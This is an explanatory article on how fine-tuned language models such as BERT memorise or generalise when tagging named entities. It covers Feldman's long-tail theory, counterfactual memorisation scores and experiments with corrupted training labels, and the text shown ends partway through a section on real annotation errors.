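# Memorisation and generalisation in fine-tuned language models, tested with rare and unseen names

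## What named entity recognition is and what memorisation means in it

Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and giving each one a class, such as person, location or organisation. Search engines, translation systems and text summarisers use it. Since about 2018, developers have usually built NER systems by taking a language model already trained at length on unlabelled text and training it further on thousands of sentences in which people have marked the names.

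An NER system can label a name correctly in two ways. It may have seen "Baghdad" marked as a location in its training sentences and repeat the label. Or it may have learned how names look and are used, so that it can treat a capitalised word after "heads for" as a probable place even if it has never seen the word. The two methods mostly give the same output on ordinary news text but differ on new names, so a single accuracy figure for ordinary text does not show which one the system used. This is part of a wider question about how much fine-tuned models learn from single examples and how much from recurring patterns. NER suits the question because a researcher can check whether each test name appears in the training data.

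### Tags and scores

Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* illustrates the task with the sentence "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad". The table adds the diplomat's first name, so that one name has two words, and shows an imperfect output beside the correct tags.

| Token | Correct tag | A tagger's output |
|---|---|---|
| U.N. | B-ORG | B-ORG |
| official | O | O |
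| Rolf | B-PER | O |
| Ekeus | I-PER | B-PER |
| heads | O | O |
| for | O | O |
| Baghdad | B-LOC | O |
| . | O | O |

B marks the first token of a name, I any later token of the same name, and O a token outside all names. The original CoNLL files use I for every token of a name, except that B marks the first token of a name that immediately follows another of the same class. These labels can be converted mechanically. A mention is one occurrence of a name in a text, and its surface form is the string itself, whatever it refers to.

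The tagger in the table proposes two mentions, "U.N." as an organisation and "Ekeus" as a person. The first is right. The second has the right class but the wrong span, and under the exact-match rule of the CoNLL task that makes it simply wrong. Precision, the share of proposed mentions that are correct, is therefore 1/2. Recall, the share of true mentions that the tagger found, is 1/3, since it also missed "Baghdad". Entity-level F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

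F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4

The same output has five of eight tags right when counted token by token, but a tagger that tagged every token O would have four right. NER studies therefore count whole mentions.

The experiments on memorisation repeatedly use two labelled collections, CoNLL03 and JNLPBA. CoNLL03 consists of Reuters news stories from 1996, with training stories from late August and test stories from December. Its classes are person, location, organisation and miscellaneous, which includes adjectives such as "Italian" and events such as the "1000 Lakes Rally". Kim, Ohta and colleagues describe JNLPBA in *Introduction to the Bio-Entity Recognition Task at JNLPBA*. It consists of 2,000 training and 404 test abstracts from the biomedical database MEDLINE, and its classes are protein, DNA, RNA, cell line and cell type.

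### How BERT assigns a tag

Many of these experiments use BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). Its pretraining, the first and longer stage of training, needs no labels. The procedure selects 15% of the tokens in a passage at random and hides most of them, and the model predicts the originals from the words on both sides. The text came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion). A model that can fill the gap in "the plane landed in ..." has already learned a good deal about names, and its pretraining text contained many particular names.

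Fine-tuning then adds one small layer. BERT first splits the sentence into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, so an unfamiliar name may become several pieces. For each piece, the model computes a vector of 768 numbers that depends on the whole sentence. The new layer multiplies the vector of a word's first piece by a matrix with one row per tag, a softmax function turns the results into probabilities, and the model chooses the most probable tag. There are nine tags, a B and an I tag for each of four classes plus O, so the layer has 9 × 768 = 6,912 weights, compared with about 110 million in the pretrained model. Training adjusts all the weights, old and new, to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct tag. The vector for "Baghdad" combines information about the word's spelling and its context, and nothing in the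 architecture separates names the model recognises from training from names it identifies by context.

With this method Devlin and colleagues reached an F1 of 92.4 on the CoNLL03 test set, and 92.8 with a larger BERT. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (Tänzer, Ruder and Rei, 2021) reports 89.35 for the smaller model with a classification layer. Devlin and colleagues had also fed in the surrounding document, which may explain part of the gap. Newer systems write out the whole sentence with the names and their classes in brackets. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition in the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) obtained 93.85 this way from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Larger models have therefore raised the score on this test set by about one point in eight years. Zhan and colleagues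 also ask whether such scores reflect recognition or memorised pairs of names and labels, since the pretraining data of large models contains so many names.

### Three things called memorisation

"Memorisation" has several meanings in this literature, and a result about one may not hold for another. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension (2025)*, for instance, distinguishes fitting arbitrary labels from reproducing training text. NER requires a further distinction because a model can also store names.

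Label memorisation means fitting a training example whose label follows no pattern that the model could have used. For example, a CoNLL03 training sentence about a cricket match between England and Pakistan breaks off after "at The", and "The" is tagged as a location, presumably because the ground was The Oval. No pattern in English makes "The" on its own a location, so a model has to store this example to get it right consistently. When Tänzer and colleagues trained BERT for 50 passes over the data, it forgot this example more often than any other. Eleven times, it tagged the word correctly after one pass and incorrectly after the next.

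Researchers usually create such examples by shuffling labels. Real annotators' mistakes are a less clear case. *Revised JNLPBA Corpus (2019)*, a later correction of the biomedical labels, lists general words such as "cytokines" that annotators had tagged as names, and cell types that they had tagged as cell lines. If annotators make the same mistake regularly, a model can learn the pattern without memorising anything in this sense.

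Name memorisation means giving a mention a label because the name had that label in the fine-tuning data. It is easiest to see when the memorised label is wrong for the sentence. In *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017) give the example of "Google", which under their labels is an organisation when it refers to the company but not an entity when it refers to the search engine. A tagger that uses only the name will get one of the two wrong. Sarkar, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Padārtha*, a collection of labelled names from the Sanskrit epic *Mahābhārata*, found that their fine-tuned models tended to interpret ambiguous names by their more common meaning.

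A tagger such as BERT with a classification layer outputs tags, not text, so it can't be asked to recite the names it has stored. In *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition*, Xia, Sedova and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether taggers are more confident about names they were trained on. They took six public taggers that other developers had fine-tuned on CoNLL03, and drew two lists of 1,651 people each from Wikidata, one of names in the training data and one of names outside it. They put the names into 400 short sentences, such as a question about what project the person is working on. They then paired names from the two lists and counted how often the training name got the higher score as a person, which would be 50% by chance. They used half of the names to find the best and worst sentences for each model, and the other half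 to test them. The training name scored higher in 69% to 75% of pairs with the best sentence, and in 59% to 70% with the worst. Names from the training data therefore seem to have an advantage, though its measured size depends a good deal on the wording. Some of the advantage may also come from pretraining rather than fine-tuning, because people named in Reuters news in 1996 are probably better known than random Wikidata entries, and BERT may have already seen their names.

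Retention of pretraining text is a model's ability to reproduce passages from the text it was first trained on. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Most of the models had not stored most of the books, but when given the opening words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly the entire novel word for word.

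*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives several definitions within this third sense. A strict one splits a training passage in two and requires the model to continue the first part with exactly the second, while a looser one accepts a near match. A passage is "extractable" if someone without access to the training data could construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. Counterfactual memorisation instead compares the predictions of models trained with and without a given example, so it can apply to a tagger as well as to a model that generates text.

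Reproducing a string does not prove that a model has stored it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point to the question "What is 2^100?", which a model may answer from memory or by arithmetic. They count as memorised only the information that the trained model holds about a string *x* beyond what a reference model, standing in for general knowledge of language, already supplies:

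memorised bits ≈ −log₂ p(x | reference) + log₂ max{p(x | trained), p(x | reference)}

If the reference model gives a string a probability of 1/1024 and the trained model gives it 1/4, the memorised part is 10 − 2 = 8 bits. If both models give the string the same probability, the memorised part is zero. Similarly, a correct tag on "Baghdad" doesn't prove that the model memorised the name if the words "heads for" would have been enough to tag it correctly.

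A model can also learn facts about a name without retaining any text that contains it. *FictionalQA (2025)* notes that language models very often learn facts without being able to reproduce a document that states them. For example, BERT may have learned before fine-tuning that Baghdad is a city, yet be unable to complete a single sentence from the city's Wikipedia article.

A model can do one of these things without the others. A memorisation baseline, for example, is a tagger that consists of a list of training strings, each with its most frequent label. Suppose annotators had marked "Baghdad" nine times as a location and once, by mistake, as a person. The baseline would label it a location all ten times, so it has memorised the name but not the odd label. A model that eventually tags "The" as a location in the cricket sentence, but nowhere else, has memorised an odd label without memorising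 a name. Neither needs to store any running text, whereas Llama 3.1 could reproduce a novel before anyone had fine-tuned it to label names.

Diera, Lell and colleagues (2022) offer some experimental support in *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models*. They fine-tuned BERT to classify emails and blog posts, had it generate a large amount of text, and searched the output for names from the fine-tuning data. Fewer than 10% of the names appeared, and a BERT model without the fine-tuning produced at least as many. The fine-tuned models had learned their task without becoming more likely to repeat names from the fine-tuning data. The evidence is limited because classifying emails may not depend much on the names in them, and because BERT is poor at generating text.

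### Rare entities and rare classes

A name can be rare while its class is common. "Ekeus" may occur once or never in a training set, but CoNLL03 has 6,600 training mentions of persons from which a model can learn what a person's name looks like. RNA is a rare class in JNLPBA, with 951 of 51,301 training mentions (under 2%), however often any single RNA name recurs. More labelled examples would help with a rare class such as RNA but would do little for rare names, because no one can label every surname in advance.

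Studies often switch between discussing rare entities and rare entity classes. The abstract by Tänzer and colleagues lists "rare entity recognition" among the tasks on which BERT largely fails. But in their main experiment on scarce data, they delete nearly all training sentences that contain one class of entity, such as locations. This makes the class rare, though the remaining sentences may well mention well-known places. Their result on WNUT17, a test set of unusual and newly emerging names, does concern rare entities.

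Micro-F1, the usual score, is computed over all mentions together, so it can stay high even when a tagger fails on a rare class. The JNLPBA test set has 8,662 mentions, of which 118 are RNA. A tagger that missed all the RNA mentions and made no other errors would still have a micro-F1 of 99.3. Its macro-F1, the plain average of the five classes' separate F1 scores, would be 80.

Rare names, unlike rare classes, occur in any large text, because name frequencies have a long tail. Sarkar and colleagues ranked the names in the *Mahābhārata* by frequency and found the same skew as in other texts, with a few very frequent names and many infrequent ones, since most figures in a story are mentioned only in passing. News is similar, but its main figures change over time, which Augenstein and colleagues call entity drift. A reader of English newswire would often have seen Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, and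 Atlanta, Bosnia and Kabul in 1996. Spelling variants and inflections lengthen the tail by splitting one name into several surface forms, and the epic also uses epithets, such as Vṛkodara ("he of the voracious appetite") for Bhīma. More labelled text therefore helps only slowly, because it brings new rare names as well as more mentions of the old ones.

The team deliberately picked verses with rare names for the *Padārtha* test set. In it, 73% of the distinct surface forms are missing from the training data, but these make up only about half of the mentions. Frequent names weigh heavily in any score over mentions, so a variant called surface F1 counts each pair of name and class once.

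### Why memorisation is not simply a fault

"Paris" refers to a city in nearly every news story that contains it, so memorising that helps a tagger. The organisers of the CoNLL task measured how well memorisation works alone, using a list of the names that had a single class in the training data. The list reached a precision of 72%, a recall of 51% and an F1 of 59.6, compared with 88.8 for the best system of 2003. A similar list on JNLPBA scored 47.7. Kim and colleagues note that such a list uses only positive information, since it records what annotators marked but not where the same words were not names.

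A model cannot label a name from memory if the name was not in its training data. It can then use only the form of the word and the sentence around it. Augenstein and colleagues give the example of "Xoxarle", an invented-looking name that may not appear in any training sentence. Like "Kenneth", it has seven letters and starts with a capital, and like "Simone", it ends in "e".

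## When a single training example matters, in theory and in measurement

If "Xoxarle" occurs once in the training data, a tagger can memorise its label. Whether that helps depends on how often the name comes up again, which nobody can tell from one occurrence. The theory of this problem comes from research on image classifiers, and researchers later tested it on language models.

### Random labels and simple patterns

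Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave random labels to the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR10, a standard ten-class collection. A network with 1.6 million weights learned every label. It was right on 9.8% of new images, no better than chance, while the same network trained on the true labels reached 85.8%. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95% of the random labels. The team had not adjusted the training settings for the random labels.

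The experiment ruled out one possible explanation for networks' success on new data, that something in their design or training kept them from fitting arbitrary labels. It did not show that networks memorise when the labels are true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reads it in the same limited way, as proof that an architecture's capacity alone is not enough to predict how a trained network will generalise.

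Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks treat real data differently from random data. They trained a network for a single pass over the data from 100 different starting points. With real data, it got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, so some examples evidently fitted patterns that the network learned quickly. With random data, the examples differed much less. When the team randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels, accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the wrong ones. One explanation, given in the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), is that examples that share a pattern push the weights in the same direction, while the pushes from wrongly labelled examples largely cancel out early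 in training. Tänzer and colleagues later found distinct phases in BERT's fine-tuning too.

Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, made random labels harder to fit without lowering accuracy on real images. But these networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly while reaching at most 78% accuracy on new images, so they must have memorised many of the real labels. The dropout result therefore doesn't show that a network can do without memorisation.

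### Feldman's argument

That last observation comes from Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), which argues that fitting such labels can be necessary for the best accuracy. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare. The learner does not know in advance how frequent each one is, and often cannot label it correctly until it has seen an example from it.

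In a training set of *n* examples, some subpopulations will be represented by exactly one example, which Feldman calls a singleton. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/*n* of all data, a test set of the same size will probably contain another member, and having memorised the singleton's label will help. If the subpopulation is a hundred times rarer, the memorised label will almost never be used. One example does not show which case applies, so a learner has to fit all the singletons to benefit from the useful ones.

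Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error:

expected test error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons that the learner gets wrong

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E averages over the possible frequencies. The ratio τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has occurred exactly once in *n* draws.

Suppose, for example, that a training set has 10,000 mentions of names and that each name is its own subpopulation. Among the rare names, 1,000 each account for one mention in 10,000, and 40,000 each account for one in a million. The remaining mentions are of common names.

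| Rare names | Expected number seen exactly once in training | Expected mentions of those names in a test set of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 names, each 1 mention in 10,000 | 368 | 368 |
| 40,000 names, each 1 mention in 1,000,000 | 396 | 4 |
| Together | 764 | 372 |

A singleton therefore recurs 372/764 ≈ 0.49 times on average, so τ₁ is 0.49/*n*. A tagger that stored none of the 764 names and guessed their class correctly half the time would make 186 avoidable errors, or 1.9% of all test mentions. More than half of the 764 names are nearly useless to store, but the tagger cannot identify which. If the training set contained only the 40,000 very rare names and the common ones, ignoring all singletons would cause avoidable errors on just 0.02% of test mentions. The argument therefore depends on having many names with a frequency near 1/*n*, not just many rare names.

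Feldman's example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common item has frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 items and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. In a task with ten equally common classes, a learner that does not fit the singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of roughly 15%.

The argument also applies when some labels are wrong. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any other label, fitting it is still the best policy, though the expected gain shrinks as confidence in the label falls. In a well-represented subpopulation, the other examples show what the label should be, so fitting a wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm.

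To say when a learner has memorised a label, Feldman compares training with and without the example. For a training procedure *A*, a dataset *S* and its *i*-th example, with input *xᵢ* and label *yᵢ*:

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[*h*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ* when *h* is trained on *S*] − Pr[*h*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ* when *h* is trained on *S* without example *i*]

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. Suppose that 98% of training runs that include the cricket sentence tag "The" as a location, and 2% of those that leave it out do. The score is 0.96, and the label counts as memorised. If the figures for "Ekeus" as a person are 99% and 94%, the score is only 0.05, since the word "official" and the rest of the sentence are mostly enough to predict the label. A name that occurs once is therefore not necessarily memorised. The average score over a dataset equals the gap between training and test accuracy,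 apart from the negligible effect of having one example fewer.

Some indirect evidence that memorisation improves accuracy already existed. Training methods that guarantee privacy limit how much any one example can affect the model, so they prevent this kind of memorisation. Feldman cites a model that reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers when trained this way and 92.8% when trained normally. But private training also adds noise, which may account for part of the gap.

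### Measuring memorisation by leaving examples out

Computing the score directly would require retraining many times for every example, or millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated it with far fewer runs. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, each on a random 70% of the training images. For any training image, they could then compare the networks trained on it with those trained without it. They used the same networks to estimate the influence of each training image on each test image, which is the change in accuracy on the test image when the training image is included.

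About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. This difference is modest, and Feldman's explanation isn't the only possible one. Many random images are easy and redundant, so removing any set of harder images would probably lower accuracy more.

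The theory implies that particular memorised examples should help with particular test examples, and the influence scores test this more directly. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these were paired with only one training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss, so the removed images had helped little with other test images.

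Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of these showed similar objects in photographs from different series. Part of the measured benefit still comes from overlap between training and test data, and a test name that also occurs in the training data is a similar kind of overlap.

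Another experiment suggests that the network memorised mostly in the layers before the last one. Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation of each image, and retrained only the last layer on the random subsets. Only 38 images then had a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. If BERT behaves similarly, a tagger stores names mainly in BERT's own layers rather than in the small tagging layer added in fine-tuning.

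### Language tasks

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, tested the theory on text. They fine-tuned the last two layers of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive (6,920 training sentences), deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic (10,000 examples each). Instead of retraining thousands of times, they estimated each score from one trained model with an influence function:

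score(*z*) = −∇P(*y*|*x*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L(*z*) is the loss on the example *z* = (*x*, *y*), and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The product H⁻¹∇L(*z*) estimates how the weights would shift if *z* counted slightly less in training. The score is how much the probability of the label *y* would fall as a result.

The examples with high scores were unusual. In the 10% of negative reviews with the highest scores, 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in all negative reviews and 15% in the 10% with the lowest scores. The words that contributed most to a high score tended to suggest the wrong class, such as "tremendous promise" in a negative film review. In the sentence-pair task, one of the highest-scoring examples required the model to accept a keyboard as a piano, and those two words occurred together only twice in the training data. Removing the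 30% of reviews with the highest scores and retraining lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. The pattern was the same in the other two tasks.

This evidence supports the theory less strongly than the image experiments do. The formula assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Zheng and Jiang checked that their scores gave the expected result on images. However, they removed examples in bulk, so the results do not show whether a given training sentence helped with a similar test sentence. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts both studies as support for Feldman, but says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

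Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues returned to retraining in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). They adapted Feldman's score to models that predict text by replacing the probability of the right label with the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. For each of three collections of about 2 million documents, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the collection. Tables, text in capitals and foreign-language passages had the highest scores, while pages built from a template had low ones. Among about 38,000 news documents with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39), because a model that had not seen one copy had usually seen another.

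A score based on leaving out one training example suits names that occur once, but it can miss memorisation of names that occur more often. If "Baghdad" occurs in fifty training sentences, leaving out one changes almost nothing, so each mention scores near zero even if the tagger labels the word purely from memory. Detecting that would require leaving out all fifty sentences together.

### Revisions since 2025

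Recent work has examined this weakness more generally. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, found that a small language model could nearly reproduce some texts whose scores were low because they had near-duplicates. They recommend looking at how all training examples influence a text, not only at how it influences itself. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that Feldman's score measures generalisation rather than memorisation, since it depends on whether a model can classify an example from the rest of the data. If two examples resemble each other but nothing else in the data, both would get low scores even if the model had memorised them. A surname that occurs twice in a tagger's training data could be such a case.

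For fine-tuning, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter test. A model that has not seen a string may still get better at predicting it as training goes on, because it is learning the language. They therefore compare the loss on a training string with the lowest loss that a model trained without the string reaches at any point:

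contextual score = (lowest loss without the string − current loss with it) / lowest loss without the string

Suppose the loss on a string is 0.5 when the string is in the training data. Without it, the loss is 0.9 at the same stage of training but later falls to 0.6. The score is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.9 = 0.44 when measured against the same stage, and (0.6 − 0.5)/0.6 = 0.17 by the stricter test, which uses the later, lower loss. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned open models on strings from artificial grammars, where they knew every rule. Even by the stricter test, the models had memorised some training strings by the time they predicted new ones best, and nearly all of them when the language was highly varied. Some memorisation thus seems unavoidable in this setting, but larger training sets reduced it, and so did temporarily dropping strings that the model had already learned, often with slightly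 better results on new strings.

On computer code, however, removing the examples a model is most likely to memorise appears to do little harm. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) used a classifier to pick out the 10% of training sequences most likely to be memorised. Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5 1.5B, a small open model, without them left its perplexity on new code (a measure of how badly it predicts text) almost unchanged, at 6.14 instead of 6.13. But perplexity averages over all tokens, most of them routine, so a loss on a few rare items would hardly change it. Errors on rare names would likewise hardly change a score over all mentions.

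A measure that needs less compute may be practical for taggers. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) records the point in training after which a model always gets an example right. On images, that point correlated at 0.81 with Feldman and Zhang's estimates, and memorised examples reached it late.

Leaving names out of the fine-tuning data would also remove the uncertainty about pretraining in Xia and colleagues' results. If several taggers start from the same pretrained BERT and only some are fine-tuned on examples containing "Ekeus", any difference in how they tag "Ekeus" must come from fine-tuning.

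### What the theory predicts for names

In NER, a name and its close variants form a natural subpopulation. Feldman's theory then predicts that if a name appears in only one training sentence, that sentence will help the tagger classify the name or a variant in the test data, mainly where the new context doesn't make the class clear. A tagger that cannot fit such single examples should lose accuracy on those mentions. The prediction applies to names in classes the tagger already knows, since BERT needs far more than one example to learn a new class.

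The loss may be smaller than the theory's simplest version implies. Feldman assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, but some names will have dropped out of the news in the months between the CoNLL03 training and test stories. BERT also starts with knowledge from pretraining. If the tagger in the numerical example guessed 90% of the singleton names correctly instead of half, ignoring them would cause errors on 0.4% of test mentions instead of 1.9%.

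If the test set excludes every name in the training data, the 372 recurring mentions in the example drop to zero, and storing the names no longer helps. Two taggers that have learned the same patterns should then score the same, even if one has also stored all 764 singletons. Fitting an unusual sentence could still help if the unusual part is its context, such as a rare layout for sports results that recurs with new players. But a test set that excludes the exact string "Ekeus" may still contain "Rolf Ekeus", and a tagger that has stored the surname would keep some of its advantage.

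## Training on wrong labels

In Feldman's argument, the labels of single examples are usually right, so storing one helps if the name comes up again. Researchers can also deliberately make a stored label useless, for example by replacing the tag on "Baghdad" in one training sentence with a random tag. A tagger can reproduce the new tag only by memorising it, so the share of such tags that a model reproduces directly measures label memorisation.

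### Three phases of fine-tuning

Tänzer and colleagues randomly permuted between 0% and 50% of the training labels in CoNLL03, left the validation labels unchanged, and fine-tuned BERT on each version. During training, they tracked F1 on both the training and validation data, and accuracy on the corrupted tokens alone. The curves fall into three phases.

In the first phase, *fitting*, the training and validation scores both rise quickly as the model learns patterns that explain most of the data. In the second, *settling*, neither score changes much for several epochs (passes over the data). This phase is shorter when there is more noise. In the third, *memorisation*, the training score rises again while the validation score falls, because the model is now learning the wrong labels.

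The last two phases differ in BERT's accuracy on the corrupted tokens. During settling, BERT matched the corrupted tags less often than random guessing among nine tags would, which is about one time in nine, because it gave these tokens their true tags. In the third phase, accuracy rose in steps as BERT saw the same examples again. Tänzer and colleagues take the steps as a sign that BERT found no pattern in the noise and learned the wrong tags only by repetition.

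Corrupting 30% of the labels lowered validation performance in the settling phase by only 0.9%. The score stayed near its best for several epochs, so the exact stopping point matters little. When no labels were corrupted, the validation score did not fall however long training went on.

Some of this robustness follows from arithmetic. Suppose that half the labels are wrong and that the errors are spread evenly over the eight other tags. Then 50% of the tokens that look like places still have the correct tag, and each wrong tag appears on only 6.25%. A model that cannot distinguish corrupted labels from correct ones minimises its loss by matching these proportions, so its most probable tag is still the right one. With evenly spread errors, this holds until eight labels in nine are wrong. The experiment therefore mainly shows how long BERT keeps predicting the common pattern before it starts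 to memorise exceptions.

### Whether patterns always come first

Tänzer and colleagues attribute the settling phase to pretraining. When BERT started from random weights, its accuracy on the corrupted tokens rose continuously, with no settling phase, and it scored lower overall. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later pretrained models of a similar design, went through the same three phases as BERT. RoBERTa was the slowest of the three to fit the noise, although DeBERTa does better on public benchmarks.

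However, pretraining alone is not enough to delay the memorisation of wrong labels. An image network pretrained on ImageNet began to memorise them as soon as the team started fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10. Pretraining does not seem to be necessary either. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to add four-digit numbers, with 5% of the training answers wrong. One training example gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. Early in training, the models correctly answered nearly all the questions that had wrong training answers, although they had never seen the correct ones. They switched to the wrong answers only later. The rule for addition is exact and 95% of the examples followed it, which may have made up for the lack of pretraining.

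Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order in two-layer networks trained on addition modulo 113, where the sum starts again from zero at 113. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the right ones. A three-layer network did the same on images of handwritten digits. Liu and Lu used the whole training set for every update, and they suggest that a wrong label can then affect the weights more than a right one. These networks differ greatly from BERT in size and design, and fine-tuning normally uses small batches. Still, the result shows that Arpit and colleagues' finding that networks learn simple patterns before noise depends on how the network is trained.

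### Finding wrong labels by their loss

During the settling phase a corrupted token has a high loss, because BERT gives its label a low probability. Tänzer and colleagues used this to build a noise detector. They fine-tuned BERT for four epochs, recorded the loss on each training example, and looked for the threshold *T* that best splits the losses into a low group and a high group:

*T* = arg min [ Σ (*x* − μ_low)² over losses *x* < *T* + Σ (*x* − μ_high)² over losses *x* ≥ *T* ]

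Here μ_low and μ_high are the average losses of the two groups. Suppose five tokens have losses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 4 and 5. A threshold between 0.03 and 4 gives a total squared distance of about 0.5, while one between 4 and 5 gives about 12, so the method uses the first and marks the last two tokens as wrong. It requires neither clean data nor the number of wrong labels.

On CoNLL03 the detector's F1 rose steadily from 94.00 with 10% noise to 97.94 with 50%. The appendix gives 90–91% in its text, but its table has the higher figures. At 10% noise the detector's precision was 92.18% and its recall 95.90%, which implies that it wrongly marked about 0.9% of the untouched tokens, compared with about 1.3% at 50% noise. Precision is lower at 10% only because there are many more untouched tokens to mark by mistake, so the rise in F1 does not mean that the detector works better on noisier data.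 Some of the marks counted as mistakes may be correct, since the original CoNLL03 labels contain errors.

### Learning and forgetting

A model can also learn a label and then forget it. Tänzer and colleagues define a *learning event* as a model getting an example right after getting it wrong in the previous epoch, and a *forgetting event* as the reverse. If a tagger's results on one token over six epochs are wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, the token has two learning events and one forgetting event. An example is *learned* if it has at least one learning event, and *forgettable* if it has at least one forgetting event. The ratio of forgettable to learned examples measures how readily a model forgets.

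| Model | Forgotten-to-learned ratio, CoNLL03 | Forgotten-to-learned ratio, JNLPBA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained | 2.98% | 16.93% |
| BERT, not pretrained | 9.90% | 25.96% |
| bi-LSTM | 78.17% | 98.81% |

The bi-LSTM is an older kind of network that reads the sentence word by word in both directions. The large gap between it and BERT would probably remain after correcting for the problems below, but the exact ratios may not. Every example is either forgettable or not, so the two shares should add up to 100%, but in the table by Tänzer and colleagues the bi-LSTM's shares add up to 101% on CoNLL03 and 102.3% on JNLPBA. An appendix also gives pretrained BERT a ratio of 1.16% on CoNLL03, not 2.98%. It lists about 702,000 examples for BERT and 205,000 for the bi-LSTM, although both learned from the same dataset, so the two ratios may not be based on the same units. The bi-LSTM also trained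 for 100 epochs, and longer training gives a model more chances to forget.

A low ratio also does not show that BERT stores single examples well, because most tokens in NER are outside any name and easy to tag, and a model that tags them by a general pattern is unlikely to forget them. The examples that BERT forgot most often were unusual. They included "The" in the cricket sentence and "GOLF" at the start of tournament results. Annotators had left "GOLF" untagged, and BERT forgot it ten times in 50 epochs.

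Adding noise made forgetting more common. In the appendix, the forgetting ratio on CoNLL03 rises from 1.16% without added noise to 4.60% with 10% noise, 9.07% with 20% and 14.36% with 30%. This would be expected if BERT stores arbitrary labels less securely than patterns, but the figures do not separate the corrupted tokens from the rest. The timing of first learning events agrees with the three phases. BERT learned most examples in the first epochs, almost nothing new in the third and fourth, and then mainly the noise.

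### Errors that people and programs really make

Annotators do not make mistakes at random. *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared random errors with real ones on the same 5,885 training sentences from CoNLL03, which contain 9,685 mentions. The researchers collected six sets of imperfect labels for these sentences. They took their reference labels from CleanCoNLL, a version of the dataset in which Akbik and Rücker had changed 7% of the original annotations to correct it.

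For each set, they also made two artificial sets with a similar amount of error. In the *uniform* version, a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class, which is close to what Tänzer and colleagues did. In the *class-dependent* version, they matched how often each pair of classes is confused in the real labels but chose the affected tokens at random. For example, if crowd workers often missed organisations, the simulated labels also leave out organisations often, but different ones.

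The team fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of BERT, for ten epochs on each set and tested it on corrected labels. It reached an F1 of 94.0 when the training labels were also corrected.

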